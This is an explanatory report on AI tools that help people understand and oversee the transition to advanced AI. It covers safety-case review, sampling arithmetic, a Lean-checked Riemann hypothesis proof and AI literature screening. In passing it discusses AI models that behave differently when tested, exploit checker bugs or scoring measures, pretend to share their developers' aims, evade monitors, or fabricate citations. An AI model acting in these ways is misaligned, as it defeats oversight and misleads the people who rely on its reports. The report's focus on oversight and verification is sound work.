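# Using AI to Help People Understand and Steer the Transition to Advanced AI

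## What these proposals aim for and the ideas they rest on

Several researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have proposed using AI to help people understand the arrival of advanced AI and decide how to respond. These tools would survey scientific literature, explain results, teach, forecast, and help groups work through disagreements. The researchers worry that many of the ministers, regulators, company directors and voters who will make decisions about advanced AI may have to do so before they understand the issues.

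The *transition* is the period in which AI goes from assisting people to matching or exceeding them at most intellectual work. It is furthest along inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26 per cent of its research and development. On a scale from the research group Epoch AI, "leading" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can do all of that without understanding the work. They quote an Anthropic employee: "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why".

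*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

Missing evidence, as well as speed, makes AI development hard to follow. In the autumn of 2026, METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI models, examined a large body of Anthropic's non-public data and estimated that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore have to take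 much of it on trust, and a better reading assistant would not help them, because the evidence is not in the report.

### Alignment, oversight and trust

*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes behaviour, goals and values in its definition of alignment, but notes that current work tends to emphasise behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good behaviour in tests has become weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

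In *automated alignment research*, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little prompting) propose ideas, run experiments and judge the results. Checking this work raises the problem of *scalable oversight*, which Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 as using a limited amount of human oversight well, and Bowman and colleagues described in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. The term now also covers methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) builds on one such method, debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer so that each exposes the other's errors. Bodkin and colleagues found progress on such methods in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading developer using them in production. They also expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm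 reviewers long before any single piece is too hard for an expert to judge.

For people to rely on AI tools for any of this, the tools have to be trustworthy, which requires accuracy, honesty, a track record and independent checks. An accurate tool gives right answers often enough for its intended use. An honest tool gives answers that match the information it has, whoever asks and whatever the subject. A tool can have one of these qualities without the other. For example, a forecasting system might answer a thousand routine questions correctly but slant its answer to one in which its developer has a financial stake.

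Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, considers how to tell whether an AI tool is biased or misleading. Evaluators could ask a tool pairs of questions that differ only in that one touches on politics or the developer's business, then compare the tone, sources and evasions in its answers. They could also test people on a subject after a conversation with the tool. If people systematically do worse on the test, the tool may be misleading them.

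Building a track record takes time, because someone has to use the tool on real questions and wait for the answers. The record also may not carry over to the cases that matter most. Finnveden proposes that a red team, a group playing the adversary, make a forecasting tool as subtly misleading as it can and then test whether people taking the tool's advice notice. If they do not notice, Finnveden argues, they should assume that an AI with hidden aims could fool them too, probably even on short-term forecasts when the situation is rare and the stakes are recognisably high. Few people could run such a test themselves. Finnveden therefore wants several technically able institutions with different political affiliations to verify the same methods, so that as many people as possible can find one they trust.

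### Checking a result and understanding it

*Verification* establishes that a result is correct, while *understanding* means grasping why it holds, well enough to explain it, apply it and notice when it fails. Suppose a home baker follows a recipe and the loaf rises every week. She has checked the recipe as well as anyone needs to. Then she moves to a town high in the mountains, where the same dough swells too fast and collapses. She can see that the recipe has stopped working, but she will know to use less yeast or shorten the rise only if she understands that gas from the yeast expands more in thin air.

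Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, apply this distinction to science. They consider a finding verified once it has passed a check that the field accepts, such as replication or a computer-checked proof, and understood only when members of the scientific community can also explain, defend and contest it. People have long relied on treatments they didn't fully understand. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works. Heidari and Mohseni would allow the same for a treatment that AI discovers, as long as scientists label it as not yet understood and give priority to explaining it.

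AI can widen that gap quickly, most obviously in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results from an internal model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check even if no human understands the argument. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) compares this prospect to chess engines, which play better than any human for reasons that don't match the concepts chess players use.

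Verification also has limits, because a system can pass all of its developer's tests even if they are the wrong tests. A proof checker shows that a formal statement follows from its premises, but someone still has to judge whether the statement captures what people meant. For AI systems, the *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs.

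People often rely on things they do not understand, as patients do when they trust a doctor. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in the patient's case some human does understand, and the patient or a colleague can question that person, whereas there is no such person for an AI result that nobody understands. Ortmann, one of the philosophers they answer, holds that reliance on AI requires only established reliability. That seems right for many uses, but it is a poor answer when people are trying to find out whether the AI system is reliable and what its aims are. Heidari and Mohseni argue that in such cases the check cannot rest wholly on the systems under examination. Under their position, a minister need not understand an AI model personally but must be able to question somebody who understands the argument for trusting it.

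### Three clusters of tools

The hope that computers could strengthen human thinking long predates today's AI. In 1960, J. C. R. Licklider wrote about "man-computer symbiosis" and predicted a long interim in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* aimed to improve people's ability to understand complex problems.

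In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) express a similar hope about the transition. They think some applications of AI could help people deal with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They sort the most promising applications into three clusters.

*Epistemic applications* help people see challenges coming and plan for them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt name forecasting tools, fact-checkers (including systems that rate how truthful other AI systems are) and tools for philosophy, which might help people avoid subtle and catastrophic moral errors. A forecasting system with a strong general record could also reduce disagreement between rival parties who both trusted it.

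*Coordination-enabling applications* help groups reach outcomes that all members prefer but none can reach alone. Automated negotiators could explore more possible deals than human teams have time for. An AI arms inspector could check compliance with a treaty without revealing what else it saw, if both sides trusted it. Tools for "structured transparency" would let outsiders learn one agreed fact from private material without seeing the rest. This suggests a way to check facts in material that companies like Anthropic redact, though only if the developer agreed. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give their plainest warnings about these applications. Better coordination could help a small clique take and keep power, and tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion or lock humanity into choices made too early.

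*Risk-targeted applications* address a specific danger directly. They include systems that screen for pandemic pathogens, better information security to keep powerful models from spreading, and automated safety research, which covers alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and control (measures that limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned). Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think safety techniques might keep up with more complex systems if safety research is automated early enough relative to AI capabilities research.

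The clusters correspond to three tasks: identifying the challenges and possible strategies, agreeing on a strategy, and carrying it out. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not regard the sorting as definitive, and the clusters do overlap. For example, a fact-checker that two hostile governments both trust is as much a coordination tool as an epistemic one. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also argue for building these tools sooner than the market would, a claim that has drawn objections. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a follow-up also from Forethought, describes more concrete tools: software that traces a claim back to its origin, automatic briefings for particular decisions, scenario planning on request, and ratings of AI systems for bias, sycophancy and manipulation.

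### AI for understanding and AI for building

Finnveden distinguishes AI that helps people understand and predict the world, as in forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, from AI that helps them build new technologies, as in coding, biological research, robotics and research on AI itself. Finnveden suspects, without being confident, that it would be good for AI's abilities of the first kind to be strong relative to the second. New technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands, and better understanding might reduce both dangers.

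This is useful advice only if people can advance understanding separately, and Finnveden gives four reasons for thinking that they can:

- Builders usually get better feedback from the world. A program runs or crashes within seconds, while a judgement about strategy may wait years for its test.
- Builders can more easily write down an accurate and precise mathematical model, and they gain more from having one.
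- Technology tends to be specialised and modular, whereas understanding a situation depends on combining a lot of messy material from many disciplines.
- Technology is typically less political. People who work on questions of understanding more often have to manage and correct for political bias.

Finnveden grants that all four have exceptions, but claims that the four hold often enough for the two kinds of work to need different methods, so effort on one set of methods may do little to improve the other.

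The same reasons suggest that understanding will lag if nobody intervenes. Quick feedback and exact models make a task easy to automate, and Heidari and Mohseni judge that AI can already do almost all the work of mathematics, theoretical computer science and large simulation studies. By contrast, AI has much less to train on in strategy and policy.

Alignment research does not fit neatly into either category. Its daily work of code and experiments resembles building, but its central question is whether a system will behave as intended in untested situations, and feedback on that is as poor as on any question of strategy. Finnveden therefore counts scalable oversight as an aid to understanding, since it helps most where feedback is poor.

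### An invented office

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer wants to release a new model and claims that it is safe. A minister asks a government office with ten analysts whether this is true. The developer has submitted a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. The developer argues that the model will not, on its own initiative, pursue a course of action that could lead to egregious harm. The supporting file holds 3,000 experiment records, most of them produced by the developer's AI agents.

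The analysts have six weeks, or 300 working days between them, but at half a day per record, the file alone would take 1,500 days. They face the *comprehension bottleneck*, where progress is limited by people's capacity to check and absorb results rather than their capacity to produce them.

METR has done this kind of job in practice. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. The reviewers objected to the size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. They based their agreement on other grounds, including METR's own tests of the model. Later that year, in its *Review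 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The invented office must also judge both whether the developer's conclusion is true and whether the developer has shown it.

The analysts' tasks, roughly in the order in which they meet them, are these:

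1. Choose which parts of the file people must check themselves.
2. Survey the research on the developer's methods, and find out where those methods have failed before.
3. Obtain explanations of the AI-produced results on which the claim depends, good enough for an analyst to use them and answer questions about them.
4. Learn the subjects that nobody in the office knows.
5. Prepare forecasts, scenarios and a briefing on what may follow if the minister accepts the claim or rejects it.
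6. Work through questions that have no answer key, such as how much risk to the public the benefits of the model can justify.
7. Settle disputes within the office, with the developer and with other ministries.
8. Check whether the office's AI tools have slanted its advice or drawn all ten analysts towards the same view.
9. Decide how far to rely on the alignment research that the developer's agents carried out, and which judgements in it still need a person.
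10. Advise the minister on what to do about the remaining doubts: give people more time to understand the model, commission more automated research, or delay the release.

If any of the office's tools run on the developer's own models, the check for slanted advice should begin on the first day.

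## Choosing what people must check when AI outpaces their reading

The invented office cannot finish the developer's file, and it also has to keep up with new research on the developer's methods. Suppose each of the ten analysts can carefully read three papers a week, or 30 in total. In January, researchers and their AI agents publish 30 relevant papers a week, so the analysts can read them all. If that output doubles every four months, it reaches 240 a week by the next January, and the analysts can read one paper in eight. A year later they can read one in 64.

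The total for the first year looks a little better, because the analysts keep up at the start. They read 1,560 of about 5,250 papers, or 30 per cent. Hiring does not help much. Doubling the number of analysts would delay the same shortfall by four months, and the office would need 640 analysts to read everything coming out at the end of the second year. An AI reading assistant that let every analyst read eight times faster, with no loss of understanding, would delay the shortfall by one year.

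The four-month doubling is an assumption. *What Happens When Science Becomes Faster Than Peer Review?* (Yglesias, 2026) summarises a 2026 position paper in which Belinda Mo used a similar figure. METR had found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months, and every four months across 2024 and 2025. Mo held human checking capacity constant and extrapolated that the gap between what agents produce and what people can check might widen by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. The top of that range is roughly what 15 four-month doublings give. But task length doesn't measure the number of papers, and Yglesias calls the exact numbers speculative. METR later estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That doesn't measure the number of papers either, but it gives the office no reason to plan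 for slower growth.

Software companies already face this problem. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray describes an economic model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu in which AI makes work cheap to produce but not cheap to judge. Human reviewers check AI-written code line by line until there is more than anyone can audit, and often the company ships the code anyway. Similarly, an office that works through its pile in order of arrival leaves most of it unread and has no reason to think that the unread part is the safe part.

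### The Riemann hypothesis, proved in 17 million lines

In November 2026 mathematicians had to accept or reject a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was far too long for anyone to read. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and holds that all the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood "trivial" set. If so, the number of primes up to any number *x* never differs from its expected value by much more than the square root of *x*. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true".

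On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He dated the work from 6 October to 16 November. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the note came with no paper, only an archive of code in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines, with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

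Alpöge wrote that the prose draft he had made with Claude ran past 250,000 pages and that he had chosen not to publish it. The page count covers the prose, not the Lean code, and it rests on his word because he did not release the draft. At 40 pages a day, one person would need 25 working years to read it, and the office's ten analysts would need two and a half if they divided it.

Nobody had to read the draft to find out whether the proof was correct. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, however the author came by the argument. Eight days before the announcement Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*,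 lists them, and the checkers answered each one:

1. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted, and Alpöge had used it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's definition and found them identical.
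4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Several checking programs, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and declared "full confidence" in it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists one independent checker that finished in 28 minutes and another that took just over three minutes. Some slower runs were still going on the morning of 22 November, but no check had rejected the proof.

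At that point nobody could explain the proof. Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of the argument. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who kept the log, told NPR that neither he nor anyone else understood the proof, but that he was more confident in it than in any other he had come across (Novaknown, *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read*, 2026). Buzzard commented that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Readable accounts followed within days. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists a rewrite of the code in about 300,000 lines, a 265-page exposition, and a 73-page account whose author states which steps he still takes on trust.

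The people who certified the proof read the definition of the hypothesis, which is about two lines of code, and the definitions beneath it. They left 17 million lines for machines to check. They could do this because number theorists agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, and someone had written that meaning down in Lean before anyone had a proof they wanted accepted. The office has neither an agreed meaning nor a vetted library definition for "egregious harm", which is what the developer's claim is about.

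### Reading a result or proving it formally

The office can read each result in its file in full, check it formally, sample it along with others, test it by experiment, give it to an AI reviewer, or postpone using it. Only full reading gives the office someone who can explain the result to the minister and answer questions about it, but it is the slowest option. At half a day per record, ten analysts who did nothing else for six weeks would get through 600 of the 3,000.

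Careful reading by people doesn't guarantee correctness either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also aimed to prove the hypothesis. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the manuscript. Within about eight hours of the posting, readers had written to Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models. A group of about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean, as McBurnett recounts. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rested on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Masullo did not regard the draft as ready, so it would be unfair to make too much of its errors,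 but the review was strikingly fast.

The usual weak point of a formal check is the formal statement. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. The proofs in those files were valid, but they proved a different statement. A mismatch can also arise when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. The Lean check therefore does not guarantee that the written argument is correct.

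The checking programs can have faults too. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that powerful AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that discoveries of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers briefly spiked. Some people worried that an AI agent trying to prove a hard theorem might look for such a bug and exploit it. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. He still built a checker with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, and the community used it on Alpöge's code. Because of this check and the number of independent checkers, a bug in a checker is the smallest worry about the Riemann proof.

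Formal checking suits mathematical results and some properties of software, but it covers little of the office's work. Most of the 3,000 records are experiments, and no proof can establish what a trained model did in a test.

### The arithmetic of sampling

A random sample can tell the office how common flaws are in the pile. Suppose that 5 per cent of the records contain a flaw. A record that an analyst picks at random is sound with probability 0.95, and *n* records in a row are all sound with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The office wants at least a 95 per cent chance of catching one flaw, so it needs the smallest *n* for which

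0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

and that is 59. Checking 59 records takes about 30 working days, against 1,500 for the whole file.

This assumes that an analyst who checks a flawed record always spots the flaw. If analysts spot only half of the flaws, each check has a 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 chance of catching one, and the office needs 119 checks, or about 60 working days. The office can estimate what share of flaws its analysts catch by adding 20 records with known errors to their pile without telling them which ones. If they find ten, they probably miss about half of the real flaws too.

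A sample of 59 works about as well for three million records as for 3,000, so the office does not have to draw more when the developer's output doubles. By the same formula, if about 13 per cent of OpenAI's 290 files had the wrong theorem in them, checking 22 files would have been enough to give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

But a clean sample supports only a modest conclusion. If reviewers miss nothing and 59 checks turn up no flaw, the office can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the records are flawed. In a file of 3,000, that could still mean nearly 150 flawed records. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take 299 clean checks, or about half of the office's working days. If only one record is flawed and the safety claim depends on it, 59 checks have a 2 per cent chance of finding it. For a 95 per cent chance, the analysts would have to read 2,850 records.

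The office therefore has to use sampling for most of the file and find another way to handle the results the argument depends on. It must also draw the sample itself, after the developer has handed over the final file, because a developer who chose the records could choose good ones. When analysts find a flaw, they should ask what caused it. If three bad records all came from one faulty script, they can ask for everything that script produced. No number of checks will catch a kind of flaw that no reviewer recognises, and in alignment work this may well be the kind that matters most.

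### Testing by experiment

An analyst can sometimes test a result without understanding it. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring software catches 95 per cent of a model's attempts to do something forbidden. The analyst can write 50 new attempts, run them and count how many the monitor catches. This takes a few days, but it does not show how the monitor would do against attempts the analyst did not think of.

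Yglesias recalls a 2015 project that reproduced significant results in only 36 per cent of the psychology studies it examined, all of them done by people. Automated research has faults too. Mo cites an evaluation of two open-source systems that carry out machine learning research by themselves. The evaluators found unsuitable benchmarks, misused metrics, results that the systems had selected after seeing them, and data leakage, in which test material gets into the training data and inflates a model's score. They concluded that someone who saw only the finished paper could easily miss these faults, and that finding them required the logs and the code.

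An analyst who reruns the developer's script on the developer's data will reproduce a leak along with the result, so the office needs fresh data and the logs. Mo proposes that research systems automatically save their prompts, model versions, settings and code changes as they work. A government office could reasonably require this before it reads a safety case, since nobody can reliably reconstruct the records afterwards.

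### AI reviewers, and whether people should check at all

AI reviewers can read all 3,000 records and flag inconsistencies, missing comparisons and bad arithmetic, and Masullo's draft shows how well they can do it. But they cannot establish their own reliability. If an AI reviewer passes 2,900 records, that means little until the office knows how often the reviewer misses a flaw. The office can measure this by planting known errors, as it did with its own analysts.

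The software engineering researcher Martin Monperrus thinks people should stop reviewing code altogether and let AI review it as well as write it. He argues that review works only when the reviewer and the author operate at similar speeds, so his rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". A competent developer writes a few hundred careful lines of code a day, which a colleague can read, but a language model produces as much in seconds. When companies make a person review all of that output, he expects reviewers to burn out and cut corners until they approve whatever arrives. He adds that AI-assisted code is harder to review than obviously bad code because it looks right at a glance, though he does not name the studies he has in mind.

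Catalini, Hui and Wu call the use of AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut". If both systems share the same assumptions, they can reinforce each other's errors and leave a company with unearned confidence. Mo similarly objects that AI-generated verification needs verification too. A similar model may be least able to detect the faults most worth catching, such as a system that exploits the measure people use to score it, or one that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Yglesias, who once studied how American federal agencies run peer review, adds that institutions can hold a person, but not a model, responsible for approving a result.

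Monperrus is right about the common arrangement in which a person must approve every item, and the reading arithmetic above puts numbers to his argument. But his rule is too strong, because people who can check only a limited number of items can still estimate how often an AI goes wrong, however much it produces. Fifty-nine checks give as much information about the error rate in a huge set of items as in a modest one, though they don't let people vouch for each item.

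He wants the checker to "live in the same technological space as the producer", which could mean either a proof checker or an AI model asked for its judgment. The objection about shared assumptions doesn't affect a proof checker, because it applies fixed rules that anyone can inspect and rerun. According to Sutherland's log of the Riemann checks, he ran them with Claude Code, a tool from the same company as the model that had helped to write the proof. That would have been a poor arrangement if he had asked Claude for its opinion of the argument. But he asked it to run other people's checking programs, and dozens of people elsewhere compiled the code and got the same export. The office has no such protection if it asks the developer's model whether the developer's safety case is sound.

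Taking people out of checking also does harm over time. Catalini says that people learn to verify work by doing the entry-level jobs that AI is now taking over, and the paper cites research in which employment among younger workers in AI-exposed roles fell by around 16 per cent. An office that stopped checking for two years might have nobody left who could start again. This seems a decent reason for analysts to keep doing some routine checks even where an AI reviewer does them better.

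### Postponing use, and a budget for the office

The office can also leave a result unused until somebody has checked it. This keeps a possible error from reaching the minister, but it doesn't establish whether the result is true, and it holds up good results too. Carter (2026), in *The Legibility Problem*, worries about useful AI discoveries being buried in output that no institution can interpret, and recommends building forums to store such findings and tools to explain them, rather than slowing down. That is sensible for science at large, where a finding can wait in a database until someone needs it. It is less help to a minister who must decide in six weeks and may find it hard to reverse a release based on an unchecked result.

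Postponement does give the office a good way to sort its file. For each record, the analysts can ask whether the developer's argument would still hold if that record were missing. If it would, nobody needs to read the record closely. Otherwise, the case depends on it. The analysts need some care with results that back each other up, because the argument may hold if either one is missing but fail if both are.

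Suppose that 40 of the 3,000 records turn out to matter in this way. Two analysts read each one separately, which takes 40 working days. If each spots half the flaws, together they spot three-quarters, as long as they don't tend to miss the same ones. Reading a random 119 of the other 2,960 records takes another 60 days. Rerunning five of the most important experiments on fresh data, at four days each, takes 20. An AI reviewer from a different company reads everything, and the analysts set aside 20 days to follow up what it flags. The total is about 140 days out of 300, leaving 160 for the office's other tasks. Before they draw the sample, the analysts should also agree how many flaws will send the whole file back to the developer, because it will be hard to be strict in the fifth week.

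If the developer's agents produce another 3,000 records in the meantime, the sample can stay at 119. But the office could run out of time if the developer's argument depended on many more than 40 results. With 400, the double reading alone would take 400 working days, more than the office has. The developer can rebuild its argument to depend on fewer results, and the office would do well to ask for this before it starts to read.

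## Using AI to survey a research literature

After checking the most important records, the invented office has about 160 working days left. Next it needs to find out what other researchers know about the developer's methods and where those methods have failed. Medicine has an established procedure for this, the *systematic review*. Reviewers write down in advance what they are looking for, search for every study that fits, and give a reason for each one they leave out, so that someone else could repeat the work. This is slow. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä cite an estimate that one review takes 67 weeks on average. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The office has six weeks for everything, so it will have to give AI tools part of each step.

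### Framing the question and searching

Suppose the developer's argument relies on a monitor, a second AI model that reads what the first one does and flags forbidden actions. The analysts could ask what share of forbidden actions the monitor misses on long tasks, and whether that share rises when the monitored model knows about the monitor. "Is AI monitoring safe?" would be too vague to search for. A chatbot can suggest ten versions of the question, but an analyst has to pick one, because the question determines which papers are relevant. The analysts should also write down their criteria for including papers now. They might include any test that counts caught and missed attempts, and exclude papers that propose a monitor without testing it.

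Language models can draft Boolean queries for the search, which are strings of terms joined by AND, OR and NOT. Tools such as Elicit, Undermind and Asta Find Papers take a question in plain language, run a search, and refine it based on the results. Cochrane, known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence, has published an overview of such tools from RAISE, a set of guidelines on responsible AI use in evidence synthesis. Under these guidelines, the tools are acceptable for getting a sense of a literature but not for the formal search, because the results depend on which sources a tool can reach. This matters for the office because a lot of work on monitoring appears in preprints, company reports and blog posts, so someone who knows the field has to list the places to look.

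Papers that the search misses never reach the later steps. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a survey of tools for keeping medical guidelines up to date, reports a method of expanding queries that found 80 per cent of the relevant papers, a measure called *recall*. If the office's search did equally well and found 100 relevant papers, it would miss another 25. The analysts can recover some of them by looking for papers that several of their 100 cite.

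### How retrieval systems work

A language model answering from memory produces text that resembles the text it learned from. Citations have a regular form, so a model can easily produce one that looks right, but nothing in the process ensures that the paper exists. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models against three databases and found that no model volunteered citations unless the prompt asked for them, so the problem arises when users ask a chatbot for references.

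Retrieval-based systems look papers up before they write. The usual steps are:

1. Software splits each paper into passages and turns every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. It converts the question in the same way and fetches the closest passages.
3. A second model ranks these and keeps the best.
4. The language model receives the question with those passages and writes an answer, tagging each claim with the passage it came from.
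5. Software replaces each tag with the paper's details from a database.

The model cites papers by tag, so it never has to recall a title or an author. If the software also rejects any tag that is not on the list, the system cannot cite a paper that doesn't exist. It can still cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support, or use a passage but omit a caveat that appears later in the paper. It also can't find papers outside its index.

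The newest large test of such systems, *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), covers *deep-research agents*, which search over many rounds and write a long report. It uses trees of linked facts from Wikipedia to build 144 research questions in 24 fields, with 44,102 points that a report might cover. Each agent's score is the geometric mean of breadth, the share of the main directions that its report covered, and depth, how far the report followed each one. The best of the 16 agents tested scored 57 per cent. An agent with 80 per cent breadth and 40 per cent depth would get the same score but would be a poor assistant for the office, since finding out how a method failed usually means following a direction in depth. Agents would probably score below 57 per cent on an office's questions about a technique too new for Wikipedia.

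The best-known evaluation of citations tested OpenScholar, a system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that retrieves passages from 45 million open-access papers. Asai, He and colleagues first described it in a preprint, *OpenScholar* (2024), and *Nature* published the work in February 2026. According to the abstract in infoDOCKET's *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models* (2026), the test set has 2,967 expert-written questions and 208 long answers in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. On a task that required combining several papers, a small OpenScholar model beat GPT-4o by 6.1 per cent in correctness. Between 78 and 90 per cent of GPT-4o's citations were fabricated, while OpenScholar's were about as accurate as those of human experts.

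GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models also invent citations when they answer without searching. In *Zero hallucinated citations*, Koellinger and Ugot ran 100 of the OpenScholar questions and found that GPT-5.2 invented 59 per cent of the papers it cited and Claude Opus 4.6 invented 62 per cent. Their own search-based product invented none. They had an interest in that result, but the explanation above accounts for it.

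PaperQA2 is now outdated, and OpenScholar beat it by 5.5 per cent. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) presented it as better than human experts at some literature tasks, including spotting contradictions between papers. The human raters who judged the contradictions were told not to consider whether either side was true or well supported. That makes sense for a test of spotting disagreement, but the office also has to decide which side to believe.

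### Screening 5,000 abstracts

Suppose the office's search returns 5,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant. An AI screener has 95 per cent recall and 90 per cent *specificity*, the share of irrelevant papers that it correctly rejects. The result is:

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 95 | 490 | 585 |
| Rejected | 5 | 4,410 | 4,415 |
| Total | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

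Only about one in six of the papers that pass is relevant, but checking them takes little time. Huotala and colleagues estimate that a person needs about 89 seconds to screen an abstract, so an analyst can check all 585 in under 15 hours, against 124 hours for the full 5,000. The five relevant papers that were screened out are the bigger worry, because nobody will look at them again.

Which papers the screener misses matters more than how many. Suppose 92 of the 100 relevant papers report that monitors catch most forbidden actions, and eight report bad failures. If the screener missed five papers at random, the survey would most likely keep seven or all eight of the failures. But screeners don't miss papers at random. The failure papers might come from computer security researchers, who write about "evasion" and "intrusion detection" and never mention AI monitoring. If all five missed papers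 are among the eight, the survey contains 92 successes and three failures, and the minister concludes that failures are rare. Recall is 95 per cent in both cases. The loss would be worse if one of the five were the only independent test of the developer's own design.

Some evidence suggests that misses follow a pattern. Huotala and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 wrongly excluded papers because it lacked knowledge of the field, while GPT-4 misread the criteria. They also found that models mostly agree with one another (a mean score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), so adding a second model may not help much. Much of that agreement probably comes from obviously irrelevant papers, but a paper with unfamiliar vocabulary could easily mislead both models.

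To estimate how many relevant papers were lost, the analysts can read a random sample of the rejects, but a sample can easily miss papers this rare. If five of the 4,415 rejects are relevant, a sample of 500 takes about 12 hours to read and has a 55 per cent chance of containing none of them. Even if the sample contained no relevant papers, about 25 could still have been lost, which would mean a recall of 79 per cent.

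A low rate of relevant papers among rejected records can still mean that a review has lost many of them. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) took 42,981 records through a whole review, using a combination of models that had found every relevant abstract in a test set. Zabaleta and Lin then read 500 of the 36,816 rejected records and found two relevant papers, or 0.4 per cent, which they reasonably call a low rate. Scaled up to all the rejects, that is about 147 lost papers, against 1,819 kept, so recall would be about 93 per cent. Because the estimate rests on only two papers, the true number lost could be anywhere from about 20 to more than 500. The perfect score on the test set could not rule this out, because that set held at most 52 relevant records.

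The office should therefore keep the random sample, which gives an unbiased estimate, and add targeted checks, which are better at finding the lost papers. The analysts can read the rejects that came closest to passing, run a separate search for words like "evasion" and "bypass", and check whether the screener rejects any failure papers they already know.

### How well screeners perform

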